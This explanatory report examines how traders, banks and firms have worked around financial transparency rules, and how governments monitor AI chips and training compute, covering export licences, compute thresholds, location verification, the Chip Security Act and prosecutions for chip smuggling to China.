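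Price explains a lot of off-exchange trading. About a quarter of off-exchange volume in August 2026 traded at the midpoint, and another 35 percent traded at the best public quote. Order size matters for some investors, but the average off-exchange trade in April was only 157 shares. Brokers often split up large orders, though, so some of those trades were probably pieces of larger ones.

Apollo's *More equity trading volume is now off-exchange* (2025) notes that every off-exchange trade is reported to a Trade Reporting Facility. An investor who uses a dark pool can therefore avoid displaying an order before the trade, but cannot keep the trade secret afterward. The 50 percent figure is thus a poor measure of how much trading escapes oversight.

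### Europe's cap on dark trading

In March 2018 the European Union began to cap dark trading in individual stocks. Its rules require trading venues to publish quotes unless a waiver exempts them, and the cap restricted the use of two waivers. The reference price waiver covers dark pools that copy their prices from a public market, and the negotiated trade waiver covers trades that two parties agree privately.

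If a single venue had used these waivers for more than 4 percent of all trading in a stock over the previous 12 months, it had to stop using them for that stock for six months. If all venues together had exceeded 8 percent, they all had to stop. Suppose investors traded €1 billion of a company's shares in a year. A dark pool that handled €45 million would have to suspend trading in the stock, but investors could move to another pool. If dark pools handled €85 million between them, all of them would have to suspend trading in the stock.

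Large orders were exempt from the cap. The minimum size for this exemption ranged from €15,000 to €650,000, depending on how heavily a stock traded.

The first suspensions under the 8 percent limit began on 12 March 2018 and covered 736 stocks. They gave researchers an unusually clean test, because the ban applied to only some of the stocks trading under the same rules. Incomplete data had also delayed the ban by two months, which separated it from the many other trading rules the EU introduced that January.

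Johann and colleagues compared 614 suspended stocks with 468 others. Suspended stocks tended to be smaller and were more often British, so the researchers gave more weight to unsuspended stocks that had resembled them before the ban. They estimated how the ban changed each type of venue's share of trading.

| Where trading moved | What traders can see before a trade | Change in share of trading (percentage points) |
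|---|---|---|
| Public order books | Prices and sizes of waiting orders | +1 |
| Periodic auctions | A likely price and volume, for less than a second | +1.3 |
| Dealers' internal systems | The dealer's own quotes for small trades | +0.8 |
| Dark pools for large orders | Nothing | +0.6 |

The four gains total 3.7 points, of which public order books received only about 1. If the aim was to bring trading back to public order books, about 73 percent of the volume that the researchers could trace went elsewhere. The true figure may be higher. Just before the ban, small trades in dark pools made up 5.25 percent of trading in the suspended stocks, so some of the displaced volume probably went to venues where the change was too small to detect.

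Periodic auctions gained the most. These venues collect orders, hold auctions that typically last less than a second, and can do this many times a day. They publish a likely price and volume during each auction but almost nothing between auctions. The law still classed them as transparent venues, so the cap did not apply to them.

Trading companies had expected the ban. Some launched periodic auctions or new venues for large orders, and several dark pools applied for the large-order exemption. Periodic auctions were also growing for other reasons. Their share rose to 3.7 times its earlier level in suspended stocks and to 1.6 times in other stocks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the ban.

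Two further checks support the results. The ban began a month late for 24 stocks that should have been on the March list, because venues had supplied incomplete or incorrect data. Trading in those stocks moved significantly to periodic auctions and dealers' systems only when their ban began in April. When the researchers looked only at stocks close to the 8 percent limit, they again found gains for periodic auctions and large-order pools. The gain for public order books was similar in size, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

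They also looked for a form of structuring, in which venues would hold dark trading in a stock just below 8 percent, but found no unusual cluster of stocks there. A single pool could have turned orders away to stay below its own 4 percent limit, but whether a stock reached the 8 percent limit also depended on trading at competing pools.

### Did the ban improve the market?

Investors seem to have expected an improvement. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published the list of suspended stocks after trading closed on 7 March. In an event study, which measures how share prices respond to news, Johann and colleagues found that suspended stocks rose about 0.25 percent more than the others the next day. The gain disappeared when the ban took effect on 12 March.

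The researchers think investors had expected the ban to make these stocks easier to trade, then learned that it didn't. One day is not long to learn that, so the reversal may have had other causes. Their direct measurements are more convincing. They detected no change in the gap between buying and selling prices or in the number of shares on offer at the best price. If anything, prices became slightly less efficient over short periods. The researchers labelled their working paper preliminary, but a British study of a different outcome also found little effect.

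That study, *Banning Dark Pools* (2021), from Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that neither the ban nor its later suspension significantly changed what large investors paid to trade British shares. Trading in dark pools was associated with lower costs. Periodic auctions offered a similar saving, but only while the dark pools were closed, which suggests investors were using the auctions as a replacement.

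### A looser cap in Europe and none in Britain

The EU replaced the two limits in October 2025. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) describes a single EU-wide limit of 7 percent, with a suspension of three months instead of six. The new limit covers only the reference price waiver, so negotiated trades no longer count towards it, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Europe to implement changes to Volume Cap Mechanism*.

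Periodic auctions, the main substitute for dark trading, remain available under the new rule. Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say* reports that the rule pushes dark volume towards them, as the old one did. Cboe's European periodic auctions handled a record €3.8 billion a day in 2025, according to Cboe (2026). Public order books with continuous trading held 42.1 percent of European volume in the second quarter of 2026, excluding over-the-counter trades, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape Q2* (2026). Their share has been falling for years.

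After leaving the EU, Britain removed its cap altogether. *Less than a third of UK share trading* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that by October 2026 only 27 percent of British share trading by value went through central order books. The FCA warned that trading across so many venues makes it harder for firms to judge how easily they can buy or sell. But it had concluded in July that the market remained liquid and efficient, and it proposed no structural intervention, according to *FCA advances package of equity market transparency reforms* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

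The FCA wants to change what different venues reveal. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes proposals to let exchanges include hidden midpoint orders in their public order books, and to make dealers publish quotes for larger trades. The first would let investors get some of the benefits of a dark pool without leaving the exchange.

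### American swaps booked in London

Banks can also move a trade to another country on paper. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that varies with the market. Losses on some kinds of swaps helped bring down large financial firms in 2008, when American regulators had little power over swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks to report their swaps and to trade the most common ones on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers.

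Congress extended the rules to foreign activities with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps, had to decide how this applied to the banks' foreign affiliates. In 2013 it chose a test based largely on guarantees. If an American parent promised to pay when its London affiliate didn't, the affiliate's swaps came under the American rules. A footnote limited this to explicit promises.

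At the time, nearly all such contracts contained a guarantee, so the test seemed to cover the market. The banks responded by removing the guarantees. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) cites a derivatives lawyer's estimate that the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. American banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest-rate swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Some American swaps markets lost 95 percent of their volume in less than two years.

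The banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates now did the trades without guarantees from their American parents, so the statistics counted the trades as European. The figures therefore measure how much business was legally reclassified, not how much risk left the United States. If a London affiliate had been about to fail, its parent might well have rescued it anyway to protect its own reputation. In American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*, Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, said that such trades could still endanger the American parents, even when they were well within the rules.

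Clients who believed they had lost a guarantee should have demanded a better price, but investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed. Clients may have assumed that the parent would still pay. They may also have had little choice, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

The banks had reasons beyond avoiding oversight. Executives said that European trading platforms were turning American banks away to stay outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to do the same. The industry association ISDA argued in *Summer Reading* (2015) that the affiliates still had to follow the rules of the countries where they operated. Some American rules still applied too, including the duty to report swaps to a central database, and the Federal Reserve still supervised the banks' global operations. As with dark pools, the trades escaped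 some rules but remained visible to some regulators.

A company that rents AI chips abroad may similarly keep using hardware that it could not have imported.

### Messages that nobody kept

American securities firms must keep copies of staff messages about their business and produce them when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* explains that the SEC regards these records as its main way to monitor whether firms follow the law. Firms' systems archive emails from work accounts automatically but usually miss WhatsApp messages sent from personal phones.

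In one group of cases, the SEC found "pervasive and longstanding" use of iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal at 11 firms from at least 2019, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Wells, BNP, Others With Electronic Communications Misuse*. Senior executives were among the users. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024) describes some supervisors exchanging such messages with junior staff whose compliance they oversaw. Firms can hardly rely on managers who avoid monitored channels to keep staff on them.

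Since 2021 the SEC has imposed over $3 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms for failing to keep records of employees' messages, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million* (2025), a tally by a company that sells compliance software. In 2024 alone, more than 70 firms paid $600 million. The penalties don't show how many of the messages concealed other wrongdoing, and many employees may have just used the app their clients preferred. The totals also don't show how many messages went unrecorded, and nobody can count those from the archives.

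Another 12 firms agreed to pay over $63 million in January 2025. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) suggested that the campaign might end there because of the change of administration.

### Defining what a rule covers

The EU's cap applied to trades that used particular waivers, and the CFTC's test depended on an explicit guarantee. Both rules were easy to avoid because firms could legally give up the feature that triggered the rule and keep most of what they valued. An investor in a periodic auction still reveals very little beforehand, and a client of a bank's London affiliate still deals with the same bank.

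Johann and colleagues recommend that transparency rules take account of all partly hidden ways of trading, not just dark pools. A broader definition would leave traders fewer substitutes, but it could also raise costs for investors who have good reasons not to display their orders. It may also be hard to maintain politically. Congress's wording on foreign swaps was broad, but the CFTC narrowed it after representatives of the five largest American banks met with the agency more than 300 times in about three years.

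The SEC's rule covers business messages on any app, so a banker who moved to WhatsApp was still subject to it, unlike an investor who escaped the cap by moving to a periodic auction. But firms' archives still did not include messages on personal phones. Employers face a similar problem when staff use unapproved AI tools. The SEC has had to encourage firms to report themselves. In the January 2025 settlements, penalties generally ranged from $4 million to $12 million, while a firm that had reported itself paid $600,000, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025).

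## How are AI chips and models monitored today?

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government can usually find out who first buys them. Tracking where the chips go afterwards is much harder, and governments mostly rely on developers to tell them how much compute a model took to train. As of December 2026, nearly all monitoring in force consists of licences, customer checks and companies' own reports. Nvidia has begun to check the location of some chips by timing signals. Meters that would count calculations inside the chip exist only as designs.

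### Export licences

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. To ship restricted chips, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. The licence gives BIS a record of the sale, but not of what happens to the chips later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveys 20 methods of monitoring and enforcement, points out that export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after the sale. The controls provide no way to do this.

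Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not import. That became harder on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for an American company.

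Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a data centre reaches the limit with roughly 760 of them. At full speed, that many H100s would need five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company could therefore train a fairly large model below the limit, but not one of the largest.

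BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't escape the rule by spreading a single system's chips across several buildings. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. To rely on that exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is doing with the chips.

Exporters need the licence only if they have "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers. BIS therefore expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls each customer. A front company that hides its real owner would give them false information.

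### Compute thresholds in law

Other laws apply to the model instead of the hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours.

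A developer can estimate its total in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the fraction of full speed they achieved. Or it can use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

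That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Nobody outside the company routinely checks this arithmetic. The survey of hardware methods found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to verify how much compute a developer used or whether it had disclosed every training run. Training compute is therefore more like a plumber's income, which is self-reported, than an employee's wage, which the employer also reports. Outside researchers can sometimes estimate the total, but only if the developer publishes enough about the model.

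Fixed thresholds also cover more models as training runs grow. According to the survey, the largest runs double in size about every six months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in 20 months. The survey cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

### What cloud companies and developers can see

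The usage records that cloud companies keep for billing and fraud detection would be useful to a regulator, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. A cloud company also can't see what its customers rent from other cloud companies.

The survey describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert as the total approaches a legal threshold. They wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. An alert set at a quarter of that threshold would go off at about 17 million chip-hours.

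Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training an AI model. In tests on ten types of model, such classifiers were 95 percent accurate. But if training is rare, most of the jobs they flag can be false alarms. For example, if 10 of a computing centre's 1,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies about 95 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when customers disguise what they are doing.

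Know-your-customer checks establish who is renting the chips. They are technically simple, but a customer that one company turns away can try another. A US executive order in October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

Nvidia now wants a customer list from each neocloud (a newer kind of cloud company that buys GPUs to rent out) before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Demand for the chips exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refuses may wait a long time for them.

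Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic monitor how people use the models they host. They run automated classifiers on requests and answers, have staff review some flagged cases, and close accounts that break their rules. They have a commercial reason to do this, but they largely decide how closely to look. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their data. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

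### Three ways to locate a chip

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Location verification is meant to detect this. An authority can check a chip's location by sending an inspector, asking the owner for a statement or timing a signal to the chip.

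An inspector can count AI chips and read their serial numbers, but visits are expensive and the owner can move the chips the next day. An inventory or other statement from the owner costs much less but relies on the owner's honesty.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that a chip's owner could fake them. Researchers therefore prefer to locate chips with a timed signal, or "ping". A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

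Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The distance to the chip in kilometres can therefore be no more than

200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. For a landmark in Singapore and a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, a 10-millisecond round trip rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even at that speed the chip would have to be within 1,500 km.

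Busy networks and indirect cables slow the reply, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. A round trip of 40 milliseconds means the chip is at most 4,000 km away, a range that includes much of China, but the chip could be close by on a congested line. A ping can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted place more easily than it can show that the chip is somewhere else. Repeating the ping helps because the fastest reply gives the tightest limit. Using several landmarks also helps because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

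Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city.

The check also depends on the right chip replying. Chips prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract it. The paper proposes identifying each GPU by the characteristics of its hardware instead. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply, which might mean someone has smuggled it or only that it has broken down.

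### What CSET recommends

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It judged the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings did better than inventory tools and inspections by video or mail, and should become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

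CSET favours a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. A single body would know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and would be responsible for reporting any that were elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would prefer a third party to run the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest. It suggests that BIS first let companies try different methods, then decide after a test period whether to require a particular one.

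CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS, a think tank that favours the technology, was more optimistic in its earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's design needs inspectors, who would add to that cost. CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that limit its value and have received too little attention.

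Nvidia already uses a version of the method. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines server data with signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large training cluster contains. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It has not said when the requirement will start.

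### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips in foreign countries, so that officials can tell whether someone has illegally diverted them.

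Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and that periodic audits at the buyer's site would count in place of a ping. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced. Air pollution near American monitors fell slightly on days when officials knew the monitors would run, and a buyer who knows the date of an audit could similarly prepare for it. But moving hundreds of servers takes time, so a few hours' notice would help a smuggler much less than a month's.

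By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 10 November Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described their inclusion as only possible. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had by then agreed to include all three measures but had not yet released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Its options and deadlines may still differ from those in the committee's version, and Congress dropped a chip measure from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

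### Meters inside the chip

Under an international agreement to limit AI training, governments would want to know what chips had been used for as well as where they were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the methods such an agreement would need most are the least developed. They include meters that count a chip's calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits. The survey rates the main monitoring methods as follows.

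| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs a large amount of computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Whether a customer is probably training AI | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Know-your-customer checks | Who is renting the chips | Needs engineering but no basic research |
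| Meters inside the chip | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

In one proposed design, a chip would contain 10,000 security blocks, each of which would count down an allowance of calculations and stop further work when the allowance runs out. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or half a percent. H100s already have counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

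The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began now, a treaty could rely on them between 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, and a treaty would need all of them to cooperate.

The survey recommends hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that international inspectors place on nuclear equipment. With such hardware, designers don't have to make a meter impossible to tamper with, but someone has to inspect it for the evidence of tampering to be useful.

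### Objections to tracking

Parts of the chip industry have opposed the Chip Security Act, and some critics say tracking can't work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers, often within opaque, layered infrastructure. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has said Nvidia privately told him the requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November.

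Foster has an interest in the bill, but other evidence supports him. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers of the ping method have demonstrated it on H100s, and Nvidia's software now monitors many chips. Such monitoring remains unproven against owners who try to fool it.

A more serious problem is that a chip's location may not show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore would return the same ping whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification can therefore help enforce the limits on where chips go, but BIS still needs customer checks to enforce its new rule on who may rent them.

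China's government worries about what else tracking might allow. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. American authorities have given China some reason for suspicion by hiding trackers in selected shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, although the trackers were not part of the chips' design. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

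Supporters reply that the bill rules out the most alarming uses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism", which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. A ping also reveals nothing about the data on the chip. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware does only what the manufacturer claims. Nvidia has made its Fleet Intelligence software open source, so buyers can inspect it, but not everything else on the chip.

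Intruders may also exploit access that a government builds for its own officials. In 1994 Congress required American telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 American officials said hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

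An intruder would learn much less from a ping system than from a wiretap. The system would show roughly where the chips were, which could interest a foreign military, but not what they were processing. CSET's central register would be a more attractive target than records scattered among many companies. Hardware that could switch chips off would be even riskier, because an intruder might be able to shut down a data centre.

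Finally, buyers may exit by turning to chips that nobody tracks, such as those Huawei makes in China. This is currently difficult, because rival chips are often slower and many developers have written their software for Nvidia's. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but American export limits and pressure from Beijing both reduced its sales there, so the forecast doesn't show that tracking drives buyers away.

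Tracking can also make the monitored channel more attractive if it helps honest buyers get their chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained to Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval.

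## How do AI chips slip out of the tracked supply chain?

Once an exporter has sold an AI chip, governments mostly rely on the buyer to tell them where it is and who is using it. Since 2025, American and Taiwanese prosecutors have charged more than 20 people over schemes that allegedly abused this trust to send chips to China. Some Chinese companies have instead used restricted chips without importing them, often lawfully.

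### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Super Micro's staff had to approve the orders, so the men and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records naming the buyer as the end user, the business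 that would run the servers.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the total it ordered, though news reports often treat it as the amount diverted. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China during a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He must testify if prosecutors ask, and he faces sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it is cooperating with the investigation and that none of its current senior leaders knew of the scheme.

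### Auditors who counted replicas

Super Micro's compliance team was supposed to make sure servers stayed with the declared buyer. In August 2025 the team audited the Southeast Asian company and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already in China and that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas. They say the conspirators set out thousands of these "dummy" servers during the scheme.

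Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Prosecutors say a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker putting serial-number stickers on the replicas on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers checks the features that are easiest to copy. The count could be accurate without showing what had happened to the real servers. Switching on a random sample of servers and having each one run a calculation would have been a much better test, because a replica can't do the calculation. A replica also can't answer the timed signals that Nvidia now uses to verify location.

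The alleged fraud also involved an insider at the seller. Liaw ran business development, so his job included winning the kind of orders that the compliance team had to question. A seller's checks are less useful when one of its senior people is working with the buyer, just as employers' wage reports are less useful when employer and employee agree to hide part of the pay.

### The other prosecutions

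EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, including the Super Micro case. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, and in one case a judge excluded key evidence. The table covers the four American cases other than Super Micro and one case in Taiwan.

| Case | Goods | Alleged method | Known pleas or charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | False buyers and false labels | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
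| Tampa, 2025 | 400 A100 chips, plus two shipments that investigators stopped | A front company, with shipment through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people |
| Atlanta, 2026 | 750 servers for $170 million, an order that fell through | Thai companies as the supposed buyers | Charges against three people |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | False paperwork and shipment through other countries | Charges against one man |
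| Taiwan, 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | False information, with most shipments through Indonesia | Charges against nine people |

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The two men charged in that part of the case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

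On the day prosecutors announced the case, the government said it would allow sales to China of a chip that made up much of the smuggled stock. Smugglers can charge extra only while legal sellers can't supply the same product, so the decision could reduce smuggling of that chip more than another prosecution would. But it would lift the restriction that the prosecutions were meant to enforce.

Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa, had never taken part in a property deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that it bought chips from an electronics dealer in Alabama and exported them. An order for hundreds of AI chips is suspicious coming from an estate agency, but somebody has to check the customer's business to notice.

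In the newest case, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. If so, at least one customer had far more money and patience than an ordinary company trying to avoid a licence.

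### A plausible buyer and a signed promise

The schemes are similar. A company with a believable reason to buy chips orders them, states that it will use them itself, and then resells them or sends them on. The statement is easy to make. It can help a prosecutor prove that somebody lied, but it can't stop the company from diverting the chips.

The Atlanta case shows how checks on a buyer can stop a sale. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, one of the defendants ordered the 750 servers in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company and certified that they were not going to China. He later paid over $20 million towards the order. When the seller prepared to review the sale, he asked it to include two other people in the emails. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the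 Thai company was on the list. The chip maker then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also fell through.

The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, so Super Micro may have helped stop one scheme before insiders allegedly helped another succeed. In Atlanta, two companies examined the sale separately, and both had to believe a false statement for it to go through. But each company gave up a large sale by asking questions. One defendant allegedly wrote that the trade brought "millions of dollars in profits per order". Honest sellers lose some of such profits when they turn a customer away.

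Taiwanese prosecutors charged an Nvidia manager in August 2026 and called him the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300 chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Fifty of the servers allegedly reached China through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Two of the other defendants worked for Super Micro, which says its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrest.

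According to a document from the Taiwanese prosecutors, staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers. The shipment through Japan contained exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, but it would also fit a buyer splitting a larger order to stay under the limit. A rule that counts each order separately can't catch a buyer who places several small ones. Adding up purchases by buyers with the same owner would help, provided the seller knows who the owner is.

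### How many chips reach China?

The American cases with a dollar value add up to about $3.1 billion, but that total is not an estimate of smuggling. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of orders, the $170 million order in Atlanta never shipped, and the Houston figure includes attempted exports. The total also leaves out every scheme investigators haven't found. A rise in prosecutions may mean smuggling has increased or the authorities are looking harder. Charges also come late. In the Atlanta case, they came more than two years after the first order.

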